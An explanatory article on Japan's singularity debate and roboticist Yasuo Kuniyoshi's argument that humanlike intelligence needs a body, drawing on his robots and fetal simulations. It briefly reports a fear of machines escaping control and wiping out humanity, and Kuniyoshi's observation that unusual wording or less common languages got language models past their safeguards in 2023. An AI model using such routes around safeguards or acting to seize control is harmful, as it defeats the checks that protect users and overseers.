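# Yasuo Kuniyoshi and the singularity debate in Japan

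## What was the singularity debate in Japan, and who is Yasuo Kuniyoshi?

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technical progress becomes too fast to foresee. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, dates it to 2045. In Japan, the questions raised by that date are called the "2045 problem" (2045年問題). They became a subject of public debate during the surge of interest in AI in the 2010s, known in Japan as the third AI boom. Deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, drove the boom. By then, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, had worked for more than twenty years on the related problem of how a machine could come to have humanlike intelligence.

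### Kurzweil's prediction

The prediction is that machines will match people at every task, that they will think as people do and be self-aware, and that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Any one of these three claims could be false even if the others are true.

Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029, when he predicts a computer will pass the Turing test. In the test, a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. In *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Matsuda (2014) advised readers not to take the year too strictly. The test also covers only conversation, a small part of "every task", so a machine could pass it and still be unable to fold a shirt.

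According to Takuya Matsuda, the astrophysicist who wrote that paper, Kurzweil also predicts that AI will become conscious that same year. To explain the prediction, Matsuda borrowed the philosopher John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI, took strong AI to mean AI with consciousness, and treated the Turing test as the way to detect it. Matsuda acknowledged that Searle himself doubted AI could be conscious. The test compares a machine's answers with a person's but doesn't examine how the machine arrives at them, so passing would be evidence that a machine can match people in conversation and only weak evidence that it thinks as they do. Kurzweil predicts that machines will do both. He expects them to have all the mental functions of the human brain, including self-awareness, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a series in the web magazine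 of the advertising company Dentsu.

Masahiko Tsukamoto, a computer scientist at Kobe University, thought people tended to miss the claim about self-improvement. In *人類とICTの未来* ("The Future of Humanity and ICT"), Tsukamoto (塚本, 2015) wrote that many people have imagined since childhood that computers might one day outthink us, but fewer have imagined those computers doing the science. Once they do, the book argues, scientific progress suddenly accelerates, and problems that had looked insoluble are solved within a few years. Tsukamoto called this inevitable if computers can outthink us. It is true that a machine better than people at everything would be better at research too, but the argument doesn't establish how fast science would advance. Experiments take time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Companies now treat self-improvement as a practical matter. Moriyama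 (森山, 2026) reported in *2026年のAI開発最前線* ("The Front Line of AI Development in 2026") that the Japanese firm ELYZA launched a research effort in October 2026 on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million, so growth that looks slow at first becomes enormous. Kurzweil found the same pattern in genome analysis and communication speeds and, according to Matsuda, extends it to the evolution of the universe.

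The year 2045 comes from a calculation in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which Tsukamoto quoted for Japanese readers. Kurzweil wrote that by the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world will spend about 10^12 dollars a year on computing. He calculated that the intelligence created in one year will then be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

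A budget of 10^12 dollars buys a billion of the thousand-dollar machines, which together perform 10^35 calculations per second. If that is a billion times all human intelligence, then all human intelligence is 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 for each of roughly ten billion people. Kurzweil therefore treats intelligence as a quantity of calculation and a brain as a machine with a known speed. Someone who thinks computers lack something that people have, other than speed, can accept every point on his curve and still reject the date.

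A second weakness is that an exponential curve has no point where it suddenly takes off. It grows by the same percentage every year, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he judged a billionfold margin large enough to count as a transformation. Tsukamoto's sudden change of curve is a different idea and needs a different equation. If machine intelligence *I* grows in proportion to itself (dI/dt = kI), the result is an ordinary exponential. If smarter machines also raise the growth rate (for example, dI/dt = kI²), the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, which is much closer to what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Steady doubling in chips is evidence only for the first equation.

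### The 2045 problem in Japan

Before the boom, Japanese discussion of the singularity was sporadic and mostly limited to researchers and engineers. One exception was SoftBank, the telecommunications and investment company, whose "New 30-Year Vision" of 2010 drew heavily on the idea. In November 2015, Dentsu-ho asked how many people would have reacted to the number 2045 just two years earlier.

Matsuda did much to change that. His popular book *The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humans* gave the debate its Japanese name. Dentsu-ho dates the book to 2012, while Matsuda's own reference list gives 2013. His 2014 conference paper brought the subject to AI specialists and set out the two fears that came with the prediction.

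The more immediate fear was that people would lose their jobs. Matsuda used the economist John Maynard Keynes's term "technological unemployment" and counted two earlier waves of it: the Industrial Revolution, which put weavers and farmers out of work, and the spread of industrial robots from the 1980s. A third wave would reach office workers as well as drivers and labourers, and he cited a forecast that half of existing jobs would go by the 2030s. He knew the standard reply that both earlier waves created many new jobs, but he argued that this one would come too fast for people to retrain, and that under present-day capitalism a few owners would keep most of the new wealth. Weak AI that is cheap and good enough could cause all this without a singularity or machines that think as people do, which may be why the fear of lost jobs had wider appeal.

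The other fear was loss of control. Matsuda contrasted Kurzweil's hopeful ending, in which some people upload their minds to computers and become immortal, with that of the film *The Terminator*, in which machines rule or destroy humanity. He pointed to the American military's drones and combat robots and saw no guarantee that they wouldn't malfunction. He also reported the extreme position of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expects people to build "godlike" machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as themselves later this century, and those machines to wipe humanity out. The paper draws heavily on films for these scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

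In January 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main learned society for computing, published a New Year special issue of its magazine on the singularity. Its subtitle was a question about whether the singularity was thirty years away. The first half contained explanatory articles and the second half invited opinions, with contributions from AI researchers, philosophers and science-fiction writers. In the preface, Tsukamoto wrote that few people in Japan knew of the concept, though it was fairly familiar in Europe and America, where states and companies were putting large sums into research. In Japan it had almost no research budget and no place in the government's medium- and long-term science strategy. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* had made the idea slightly better known, but people still did not take it seriously. Tsukamoto wanted a much larger debate, led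 by the society's own members, because many people alive at the time might live to see the singularity.

On 29 September 2015, the Japanese edition of *WIRED* held a "Singularity Summit" at Toranomon Hills in Tokyo, with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry as an official partner. Dentsu-ho reported that tickets sold out quickly, the organisers added an overflow venue, and more than 600 people came, the most for any event the magazine had held in Japan. Matsuda repeated Kurzweil's timetable and said the United States, Europe and Japan were investing in this research in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1. He warned that countries that missed the singularity would sink to the level of developing nations.

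Ben Goertzel, who helped to found the research field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), explained that engineers program existing, specialised AI to drive a car, whereas a general system could also learn to drive a truck or a motorcycle. He cited expert forecasts with a median date of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, both much later than Kurzweil predicted, but thought the gap between the two would be less than 20 years. Dentsu-ho's writer got the impression that experts no longer asked whether such machines would come, only when. The event was a poor place to measure expert opinion, however, because the audience had bought tickets to a singularity summit.

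Hiroshi Yamakawa, head of an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, gave deep learning as the technical reason for the new confidence. Computers had long been good at things adults find hard, such as calculation and formal symbols, but bad at things small children do easily, such as seeing and moving. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yamakawa said deep learning had made progress possible on the tasks children find easy, so research could now follow the order in which people develop, from the senses and movement up to language. Two years earlier, he had started a study group on brain-like AI with two colleagues, one of them Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who became one of the best-known voices of the boom.

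### Yasuo Kuniyoshi

Kuniyoshi was working on the child's half of the problem long before deep learning. His early research was on robots that learn by watching. *Teaching by Showing* (Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba, 1991) described a system that watched a person pick up objects and put them down, recognised the actions as they happened, and turned them into a sequence of commands for a robot. Engineers usually wrote such commands by hand.

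Two years later he took the recognition step further with Hirochika Inoue, a University of Tokyo roboticist. In *Qualitative Recognition of Ongoing Human Action Sequences*, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Kuniyoshi and Inoue (1993) reported that a machine might describe a task in symbols while a person was still carrying it out. They began by noting that social animals, including humans, are very good at observing, understanding and reacting to what others do, and judged that no agent could behave intelligently among others without this ability. The paper already shows the interest in intelligence as something that happens between a body and its surroundings, including other people, more than twenty years before the summit in Tokyo.

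His later work includes both research on the body and deep learning. *Yasuo Kuniyoshi*, an entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists work on robots that pole-vault and play badminton, soft robots driven by air, and computer simulations of a human fetus in the womb. One of the fetal simulations, from 2013, examined how touch from the amniotic fluid guides the growth of the part of the brain that maps the body. These projects fit his belief in embodiment, the idea that a body's structure and its physical contact with the world shape behaviour and thought. The list also includes a good deal of deep learning, so any comments he has made about the limits of current AI come from someone who uses it. Examples include a robot that learned to peel a banana from human demonstrations (2022), a study of the language model BERT (2021), and one of how well GPT-4 judges the beauty of images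 (2024).

Kuniyoshi has worked at the University of Tokyo throughout the period of the debate. His entry in the national researcher database, NII's *Kuniyoshi Yasuo*, lists him as a professor in the university's school of interdisciplinary information studies by 2005 and in its Graduate School of Information Science and Technology from 2006 to 2026. The University of Tokyo's profile, *KUNIYOSHI Yasuo*, gives his research themes as developmental cognitive robotics, brain information processing, humanoid robots, and emergent and adaptive intelligence. Developmental robotics is the attempt to build machines that acquire their abilities in stages, as infants do.

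On 29 September 2016, a year to the day after the *WIRED* summit, the University of Tokyo called a press conference to present its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, with Kuniyoshi as the intended director. The university's announcement, *東京大学 次世代知能科学研究センターを設置* (2016), set the opening for 1 October 2016 and laid out a ten-year plan to 30 September 2026. The centre would bring together AI researchers from across the university and involve the humanities, medicine and other fields. Its stated aim was to get past "the framework and limits" of existing AI. Its two main subjects were "dynamic real-world intelligence", a successor to deep learning built on interaction and changing information, and "human-like artificial intelligence", systems that would understand people's minds, values and ethics.

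That wording is the university's and doesn't necessarily reflect Kuniyoshi's own opinions. Still, it gave him an institutional stake in the claim that deep learning has limits, at the height of an AI boom driven by deep learning. He also became a representative of the university's AI research as a whole. In 2022, the university formed a council to map that research and draw up a common vision for it. Kuniyoshi chaired the council and Matsuo attended as an observer, according to the membership list in the University of Tokyo's *東京大学の人工知能研究に関する懇談会（東京大学 AI 懇談会）について*.

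On 1 December 2025, according to the news list of the University of Tokyo AI Center, Kuniyoshi also became programme director of Moonshot Goal 3, a state research programme that aims to have self-learning robots living alongside people by 2050. The AI Center has outlasted its original ten-year term, and he still runs it. *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* ("Can AI Have Humanity and Morality?") (Moriyama [森山], 2026), a report of a lecture he gave on 13 November 2026, lists him as the centre's director, a professor in the graduate school and head of the Moonshot programme.

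## What did Kuniyoshi say about AI surpassing people, and where?

Searches in Japanese and English found no public statement by Kuniyoshi about the singularity, Kurzweil or the year 2045. The Japanese searches paired his name with シンギュラリティ (singularity), 2045年 (the year 2045) or 人間を超える (surpass humans). They did not cover 国吉, a simpler spelling of his surname that newspapers use, or the programmes of events about the singularity, so he may still have made such a statement. Any claim that he was sceptical of the singularity is therefore an inference from his remarks about AI in general, which come mainly from 2017, at the height of the third AI boom, and from 2024 to 2026.

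### The University of Tokyo feature of 2017

Kuniyoshi's fullest early statement is in the University of Tokyo's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind*, an English-language feature from 2017. Takehiro Mizutani interviewed him and wrote the text for general readers.

The argument starts from the concession that some AI systems, including those for speech recognition and automated driving, already did their tasks as well as people or better. This overstated what self-driving cars could do in 2017, and a caption in the same feature is more cautious: they "most likely will one day" take people where they ask to go. But each system could do only its own job. A chess program, for example, couldn't drive. Mizutani wrote that existing AI was incapable of any action beyond those its creators intended.

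The feature illustrates this with a self-driving car. A passenger asks to go to the University of Tokyo, but suddenly feels sick and faint on the way. A human driver would head for a hospital, but the car continues to the university unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise.

A programmer could easily add a rule for sick passengers, but the next passenger might get a call saying their house is on fire, which would need another rule. No list could cover everything that might change the purpose of a journey. AI researchers call this the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a system to tell which facts matter in an open-ended situation. The feature does not use the term, but the car is a good example. A human driver copes without such rules by knowing why people make journeys and what matters more to them than arriving.

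Taken literally, the claim about creators' intentions is too strong. Programs often do things nobody intended, as software bugs show, and engineers don't specify line by line how a system that learns from data will behave. The claim is more plausible if it is about purposes. The car has a destination but doesn't understand why the passenger wanted to go there, so it can't recognise when the reason no longer holds.

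Mizutani then argued that existing AI fails in unforeseen situations because it does not "think" as people do, and that it must do so to be truly intelligent and highly adaptable. The car example shows that a machine needs some way of handling the unforeseen, but not that it has to think like a person. Someone could accept everything in the feature about the AI of 2017 and still expect engineers to find another way to make AI adaptable.

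Most of this is Mizutani's paraphrase. The only direct quotation in the passage concerns method. Kuniyoshi said it was "necessary to understand the nature of human intelligence" and the basic principles behind human behaviour. The paraphrase is probably fair, since the quotation follows from it, but the sweeping phrase about creators' intentions may not be Kuniyoshi's.

The rest of the interview suggests that Kuniyoshi did not think human-like machines were impossible. Mizutani reported that he had wanted to develop a truly intelligent, human-like robot since he was a student, thirty years earlier. Kuniyoshi recalled that few other researchers shared this interest and that people at conferences told him it was a great idea that would never work. He said he persisted "precisely because I was told it was impossible".

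### The *Japan Times* column and Kuniyoshi Sakai

A second item from 2017, a column in The Japan Times on 15 April, adds less than it seems to. Its writer had been thinking about Kuniyoshi's work since seeing the Hollywood remake of *Ghost in the Shell*. The original, a 1995 Japanese animated film, is set in 2029, in a world where AI and cyborgs are commonplace. Kurzweil also predicted that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the column's opening does not mention him.

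The columnist quoted Kuniyoshi as hoping to build a robot with the "real ability to understand correctly what people are saying", which would converse naturally by drawing on "its own experiences and bodily sensations". The university's feature has the same quotation, with one verb changed, and the same figure of thirty years. The columnist may have taken both from the university. The feature gives only its year of publication, so it is uncertain which appeared first, but it is safer to count the two as one statement.

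Kuniyoshi's robot would have to understand what it hears, and that understanding would have to come from living its own life in a body, so passing the Turing test would not be enough. The columnist also described the goal as "an utterly convincing artificial being", which differs from what Kuniyoshi described because a machine could be convincing just by imitating people well.

That same spring, Kuniyoshi Sakai, another professor at the University of Tokyo, said that claims of a singularity in 2045 "have no scientific basis". He was speaking with Yoshiharu Habu, a professional player of shogi (Japanese chess), for the April 2017 issue of the magazine *Chuokoron*. The Foreign Press Center Japan summarised their discussion in English in *AI and Humans* (2017). English readers could confuse Sakai with Yasuo Kuniyoshi, because "Kuniyoshi" is Sakai's given name and Yasuo Kuniyoshi's surname, and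 both men used self-driving cars as examples.

Their arguments differ, however. Sakai called it an "unwarranted concern" that AI would take people's jobs once it surpassed them, and suggested that the singularity would come "at the point that humans give up". On his account, machines could overtake people without improving, because people's own abilities could decline. He worried that people might shift responsibility onto the machine when an automated car causes an accident, and that they might lose the ability to make sound decisions if they rely on AI for efficiency. He thought this would lead to the decline of civilisation.

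Sakai also said that nobody could settle whether AI could have a mind like a person's until scientists had explained what a mind is, and that they had not yet agreed on a definition. Kuniyoshi agreed that researchers needed to understand human intelligence first, but he treated this as a research programme and was already building robots to pursue it. He said nothing in 2017 that matches Sakai's verdict on 2045. Attributing that verdict to him would suggest he had stated a scepticism that is only inferred.

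### From ChatGPT to the Moonshot programme

By 2024, the AI people compared themselves with was the large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. In slides for the education ministry that June, Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo wrote that GPT, the family of such models behind ChatGPT, does not really understand meaning. He also wrote that the training meant to suppress its improper answers is shallow and fails outside the range of its training data. The subtitle of *From Embodiment to Super-Embodiment* (Kuniyoshi, 2024), a paper for fellow roboticists in the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics*, gives his aim as "open-ended and human aligned" intelligence.

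His next statements came with an official target. Japan launched its Moonshot programme in 2020 to produce disruptive inventions. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *AI robots becoming partners that support life* (2022) already gave 2050 as the date for Goal 3, and worded the goal to include robots that adapt to their environment and "evolve in intelligence". Kuniyoshi became director almost four years later, so he inherited the goal and the date.

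He has since restated the goal in stronger terms in his director's message, which appears under his University of Tokyo title on a programme page last updated on 24 September 2026. He wants general-purpose, autonomous humanoid robots to support every part of society by 2050 and to greatly improve people's well-being. They would be a kind of infrastructure, present everywhere and ready for emergencies or labour shortages. He writes that they must therefore be able to do basically anything people can do.

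Kuniyoshi lists five requirements for robots. They must understand people, learn on the spot, be safe around people, work as capably as people and adapt readily to their surroundings. He says meeting these requirements would be a breakthrough and asks for ideas that do not simply extend existing work.

The projects the programme adopted for 2026 give a better idea of what "anything" means in practice. Kento Kawaharazuka, a lecturer at Kuniyoshi's own centre, aims for a humanoid that by 2050 can do all the physical work an employer could give a part-time worker. Kensuke Harada of Osaka University is developing humanoids for construction sites and other difficult places, and hopes to have them in practical use at a limited number of sites by 2030. Both goals are ambitious, but they concern physical work, and a robot could meet Kawaharazuka's without being able to do the job of a surgeon or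 a physicist.

### The lecture of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Kuniyoshi gave a lecture titled "Rethinking Physical AI: From Embodiment and Cognitive Development to Humanlike Intelligence" to engineers at a Society of Instrument and Control Engineers conference at the University of Tokyo. Physical AI is AI that controls robots and other machines in the real world. He said he was speaking as "Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo", not as programme director, and would draw on public documents. The journalist Kazumichi Moriyama (森山) reported the lecture on 2 December for MONOist, a manufacturing news site.

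Kuniyoshi envisaged more than twice as many humanoid robots as people, working in factories, on farms and in disasters. If he meant Japan, which has about 120 million people today, that would be over 240 million robots. He called this a "robot cloud". In cloud computing, customers share a pool of computers and use them as needed. In his plan, robots would already be everywhere, and the system would send them wherever people needed help. Machines built for one task could not be reassigned like this, so he wanted general-purpose robots and thought the human form was a strong candidate.

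His main reason was Japan's shrinking and ageing population. Construction firms, manufacturers and farms are short of workers, and some businesses cannot continue even though they have equipment and orders. Kuniyoshi said he believed that large-scale use of AI robots was the only way to keep society going, though Japan's need for such robots doesn't make them easier to build. His concern is nearly the reverse of Matsuda's fear that there would be too few jobs for people.

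He also said that "well-being" meant more than replacing workers and raising productivity, and gave the example of a woodworking shop. A skilled craftsman keeps refining the work while a humanoid helps, learns the craft and later teaches it to newcomers. The robot would need to be very capable to learn a master's skill well enough to pass it on. Kuniyoshi presented the robot as a colleague who helps the craft develop. In Moriyama's account, he didn't explain what would keep an owner from employing only the robot.

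Kuniyoshi cited a think tank's estimate that the world market for humanoids would reach 8.7 trillion dollars in 2050, about 3.5 times the size of today's car industry. He argued that Japan had little chance of winning by copying the United States and China, which are far ahead in large AI models, simulation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In his view, Japan still had to develop its own basic models because it might lose access to foreign ones, but it should also build an early lead in embodiment, cognitive development and "humanity". He has worked on these subjects for decades, so he has the expertise to judge their promise but also a professional interest in Japan funding them.

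### Do the later statements fit the earlier ones?

Kuniyoshi's 2017 claim and his 2026 message fit together well on adaptability. The car in the 2017 feature failed because it could not respond to an emergency that nobody had planned for, and the robots in the 2026 message must respond flexibly in emergencies and learn on the spot. Both texts describe this ability as something researchers still have to achieve, and neither calls it impossible. The 2017 claim was explicitly about "existing" AI, so Kuniyoshi did not have to abandon it to direct a programme intended to build something better.

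The programme fits Kuniyoshi's 2017 view less closely on whether machines must think as people do. He treated this as a condition of true intelligence in 2017, but he doesn't mention it in any of the five requirements in his message as director, and the programme supports work that starts from mainstream AI. For example, Sho Sakaino of the University of Tsukuba is combining fine control of force with a vision-language-action model, a type of generative AI that turns images and instructions into movements. If a robot like that could do anything people can, the programme would have succeeded and the 2017 condition would look unnecessary. Kuniyoshi hasn't dropped the idea, since he used "humanlike intelligence" in the title of the lecture he gave in his own name. As director, he may be spreading the programme's money across several approaches.

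The 2050 date is also new. Kuniyoshi gave no date in 2017, and he adopted this one from a target set by others. Research funders set targets to direct effort, and a director can work towards one without thinking it likely. He presented the same vision when he was not speaking as director, which suggests that he takes it seriously, but Moriyama reports no estimate from him of how likely it is to come true.

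None of these statements describes machines that surpass people in general. According to the 2017 feature, AI can be better at set tasks, and the goal in the 2026 message is robots that work as well as people do. The Moonshot robots would improve themselves only in a limited sense. Jun Morimoto of Kyoto University, for instance, wants a humanoid to build up its abilities in stages by deciding for itself what to try next. People also learn through this kind of practice, which is different from an AI designing a better AI. Anyone who expected Kurzweil's singularity in 2045 would have little reason to set a goal of making robots as capable as people by 2050, unless they thought robot bodies would lag far behind AI. The 2050 date is therefore some evidence that the programme's planners were not counting on a singularity, but it is weaker evidence about Kuniyoshi, who did not choose it.

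## Why does Kuniyoshi think human-like intelligence needs a body?

Kuniyoshi has made few forecasts, but he has explained at length why he thinks a mind needs a body. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, asked how a machine could act for itself and get along with people in circumstances that neither its programming nor its training covered. Combined with the 2017 feature and his 2024 slides for the education ministry, the paper gives an argument with four steps:

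1. A machine can adapt to situations nobody foresaw only if it thinks as people do.
2. Human thought grows out of a body's interaction with its surroundings.
3. AI that learns only from data lacks that foundation.
4. Such AI will therefore fail when it meets something outside its training.

Kuniyoshi does not set the argument out in this form, and the first claim in the list is a paraphrase by the writer of the 2017 feature. The argument also needs a body to be the only way to arrive at human-like thought. Even if human thought always grows out of a body, there may be other ways, and evidence about how people develop can't rule them out by itself.

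### The body as a constraint

In the 2024 slides, Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo defined embodiment as a consistent constraint that gives structure to all of an agent's interactions. He wrote that it is more than the equipment through which a robot's AI senses and acts.

His 2019 paper gives the example of swinging an arm. The hand can follow infinitely many paths, but the distances between neighboring joints never change. If *e* and *w* are the positions of the elbow and wrist, and *L* is the length of the forearm, then |*w* − *e*| = *L* at every moment. This equation holds for every movement, including ones the person has never made. A neural network trained on examples of inputs and correct outputs has no such guarantee when an input is unlike the examples.

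A body can also do work that would otherwise need a computer. The slides show a pair of mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computation. The engineer Tad McGeer described this type of legs in 1990. Gravity moves them, and their shape and weight are enough to produce steps.

Kuniyoshi goes further in the slides, suggesting that embodiment could ensure that an AI keeps to certain standards even in situations it has never encountered. But the constraint in the arm example is geometric, and an arm satisfies it whether it is hitting someone or helping them up. His claim about shared bodies is more modest. He wrote in 2019 that people can make sense of what a dog does, and that a robot with a body partly like ours could not behave in a way totally bizarre to us.

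### Symbol grounding and the frame problem

Kuniyoshi wants such a constraint because of two old problems in AI. One is symbol grounding, the problem of how a system's symbols get their meaning from the world. Suppose a robot has separate programs for seeing and gripping, which exchange the symbol CUP. The seeing program correctly applies the symbol to a paper cup, but the gripping program handles every cup as if it were china, so it crushes this one. Kuniyoshi argued that engineers can't build a robust robot by joining independent units for recognition, action and language, because the same symbol can come to mean different things in different units as situations change.

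The self-driving car with the sick passenger was an example of the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter. In the slides, Kuniyoshi used Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a person or letting one come to harm through inaction, to illustrate both problems. He asked what "harm" is. A robot following the law would have to know what the word refers to, though a surgeon's cut and an attacker's can look alike. It would also have to decide which consequences to check. Because the law covers inaction, these include those of everything the robot is not doing.

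In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid the grounding problem by doing without internal symbols. His robots consisted of simple units, each connected directly to the world, which worked together because they moved the same body. Kuniyoshi accepted this approach for insect-like behaviour but thought it unlikely to extend to thought and communication, which need internal representations. *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents* similarly objects that such robots operate only in the present and can't use predictions of the future to guide their actions.

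Kuniyoshi's alternative is a single system that develops. It would start with simple movement and touch and, while running continuously, acquire one ability after another, up to human-like cognition. Each ability would build on earlier ones, so the system's words would stay connected to its experience. By 2019, researchers had built robots that modelled parts of this process, such as imitation, shared attention and early language. Kuniyoshi warned that modelling each ability separately would bring back the original problem of joining them together. He expected one continuously developing system to solve all these problems, but such a system was still a goal.

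Kuniyoshi said less about how a body would solve the frame problem. His work on a robot that gets up off the floor offers the best clue.

### The robot that rises from its back

Kuniyoshi's team first published an account of the rising motion in the early 2000s and gave a fuller one in a Japanese journal. *Dynamic Roll-and-Rise Motion by an Adult-Size Humanoid Robot* (Kuniyoshi, Ohmura and colleagues, 2005) described a humanoid that went from lying flat to a crouch within two seconds. The robot was 150 centimetres tall and weighed 70 kilograms. It swung its legs up, brought them down and rolled forward onto its feet.

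The standard way to control a humanoid was to steer it through a series of planned positions and correct any deviation. That is very hard when the body is rolling and hitting the ground in ways nobody can predict exactly. The team used motion capture to study how people perform the same movement and found that their motions varied widely except at a few critical points. The most important is when the soles of the feet touch the ground, which the 2017 University of Tokyo feature calls a narrow "gateway". The team therefore concentrated control on the critical points and relied on the body's momentum for the rest of the movement.

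The results supported this approach. Successful and failed attempts differed in when the robot put energy into the movement, but not reliably in the movement's overall path. The project's final report, *Knacks and Focuses of Whole Body Movement* (Kuniyoshi, 2005), drew on hundreds of trials with the real robot. It also described an experiment in which people judged whether someone else's attempt would succeed. The observers paid attention to much the same points that the performer had to control.

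In the 2024 slides, Kuniyoshi linked these critical points to "meaning". He may mean that a body helps determine what matters, because physics makes a few moments in a movement decisive and leaves the rest free to vary. This would partly answer the frame problem, but only for a task whose goal is already fixed. The researchers chose the goal and worked out the strategy by studying people. The mechanics of standing up don't determine whether a robot should stand up, and the passenger's illness matters for reasons unrelated to how a car moves.

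Another of his robots came closer to handling the unforeseen. It looked like an insect with 12 legs, each driven by the simple equation *f*(*x*) = 1 − *αx*². When each result goes back into the equation as the next *x*, values of *α* between about 1.4 and 2 can produce a chaotic series that never settles or repeats. The robot had no program for coordinating its legs. They influenced one another mainly by moving the body they shared, and a regular gait appeared within seconds. When the robot hit a wall, the gait broke down. About two and a half seconds later a new one emerged, and the robot moved off in another direction.

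This is an example of emergence, ordered behaviour that arises from interacting parts without being programmed. The robot adapted with no training and no reward. But it didn't think as a person does, so its behaviour counts against the claim that adapting to the unforeseen requires human-like thought. Kuniyoshi could answer that escaping from a wall is a very low level of adaptation, and that the claim is about changes of purpose. The robot had no purpose to change, so the experiment offers no evidence about such changes.

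### The simulated fetus

If intelligence starts with the body, it makes sense to look for its origins before birth. Kuniyoshi and his colleagues built a computer model of a human fetus at 32 weeks and published their main results in 2016. The body had 21 rigid parts, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors, and it floated in simulated amniotic fluid inside an elastic sphere. A simplified spinal cord drove each muscle separately, so any coordination had to come through the body. The cerebral cortex had 2.6 million model neurons and 5.3 billion connections, laid out using brain scans of 15 preterm babies. A connection between two neurons grew stronger when one fired just before the other.

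The team let one fetus move and learn in the womb for 1,000 simulated seconds. An identical one spent the same time on a flat surface, as an extreme version of premature birth. The team then stimulated each part of the body and recorded how the cortex responded. The cortex that had learned in the womb responded more strongly, and its responses to different body parts were more distinct. Of the areas that responded to signals about muscles and joints, 21% handled several body parts together after learning in the womb, compared with 32% after learning outside it. The results were consistent across five simulations in each condition.

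In the womb, fluid presses on the whole of a moving limb, so touch sensors on the same limb tend to fire together, while different limbs move fairly independently. On a hard surface, a push with the leg also changes the pressure on the back, which makes body parts harder to tell apart. The team then moved the brains trained in each setting into identical newborn bodies and had an arm move in front of the eyes. The brain trained in the womb responded more strongly to the combination of sight, touch and movement.

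An earlier, simpler model tested the effect of the body more directly. Simulated fetuses learned to make more jerky movements and then to touch their faces more often, the same order seen in human fetuses. Both changes were larger when the team concentrated the touch sensors on the face, hands and feet, as in people, than when it spread them evenly. Because both versions used the same learning rule, the difference came from the body.

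Studies of real babies give the general idea some independent support. Researchers led by University College London measured newborns' brainwaves as the babies kicked in their sleep, according to Neuroscience News' *Babies Kicking in the Womb Are Creating a Map of Their Bodies*. A movement of the right hand set off activity in the part of the left brain that processes touch for that hand. In *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, Fagard, Esseily and colleagues (2018) reviewed observations and experiments on fetuses and also concluded that a fetus can start to build a map of its body from its own movements.

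A map of the body is still far from thought, but in his 2019 paper Kuniyoshi hypothesized how one could lead to the other. A fetus that touches its own face feels the touch in two places at once and can learn to predict it. After birth, other people also touch the baby, and its own movements don't explain those touches. Learning to account for them could teach the baby to distinguish itself from others and eventually to infer what they see, feel and want. The simulation modelled only the beginning of this process. Kuniyoshi acknowledged that it left out motivation, emotion and the internal organs, and represented genes only indirectly.

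The experiment compared two environments for the same body, so it could not test whether a system without a body could become intelligent, a question that matters for the singularity debate. The body was also simulated. If simulated touch can give a neural network what it needs, then Kuniyoshi's theory requires signals with the right structure, which a good enough simulation might supply in a data centre.

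### The 2024 presentation on meaning and morals

By 2024, Kuniyoshi was applying the argument to language models. When he complains that GPT does not really understand meaning, he is making a claim about symbol grounding, that the model learns how words relate to other words but has never felt or handled what they describe. One objection is that people with bodies wrote the text. Their descriptions of heat, weight and pain contain a lot of information about the physical world, and a model may learn much of it secondhand. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on whether "understanding" refers to what a system can do or to how it came to do it.

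Kuniyoshi called reinforcement learning from human feedback shallow. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. He objected that it works by controlling the output, and gave examples from 2023 in which unusual wording or a less common language got past a model's safeguards. Those examples, which concern older models, show that the training did not cover every way of asking, but not that a body would fix the problem, since people have bodies and others still talk them into doing harm.

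Kuniyoshi wants morality to come from deeper in the system. In the slides, he cited experiments in which six-month-old babies preferred a character who stopped an attack, and others in which infants punished an aggressor. Because these children could not yet talk, he considered their moral sense very different from that of language models and suggested that it grows out of the body, movement and emotion. He also cited brain research on the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the emotional system behind the forehead. This area responds to beauty and moral goodness, and damage to it can change people's moral judgements. Emotion in turn depends partly on signals from the heart, lungs and gut, as when an immoral act makes someone feel sick.

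The studies make it plausible that emotion and morality are linked in people, but they don't show that the link starts with bodily experience. Babies may inherit moral tendencies, and they have also spent months watching other people. A moral sense based on bodily feeling could also be unreliable, since people have felt disgust at harmless strangers. Kuniyoshi called the path from body to moral judgement an unsolved problem and labelled his diagram of it the outline of a hypothesis.

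### The argument and AI in 2026

Kuniyoshi's argument applies most directly to Kurzweil's claim that machines will think as people do. If Kuniyoshi is right, a computer will not think like a person just because it performs as many calculations as a brain, but a robot might if it developed the way a child does.

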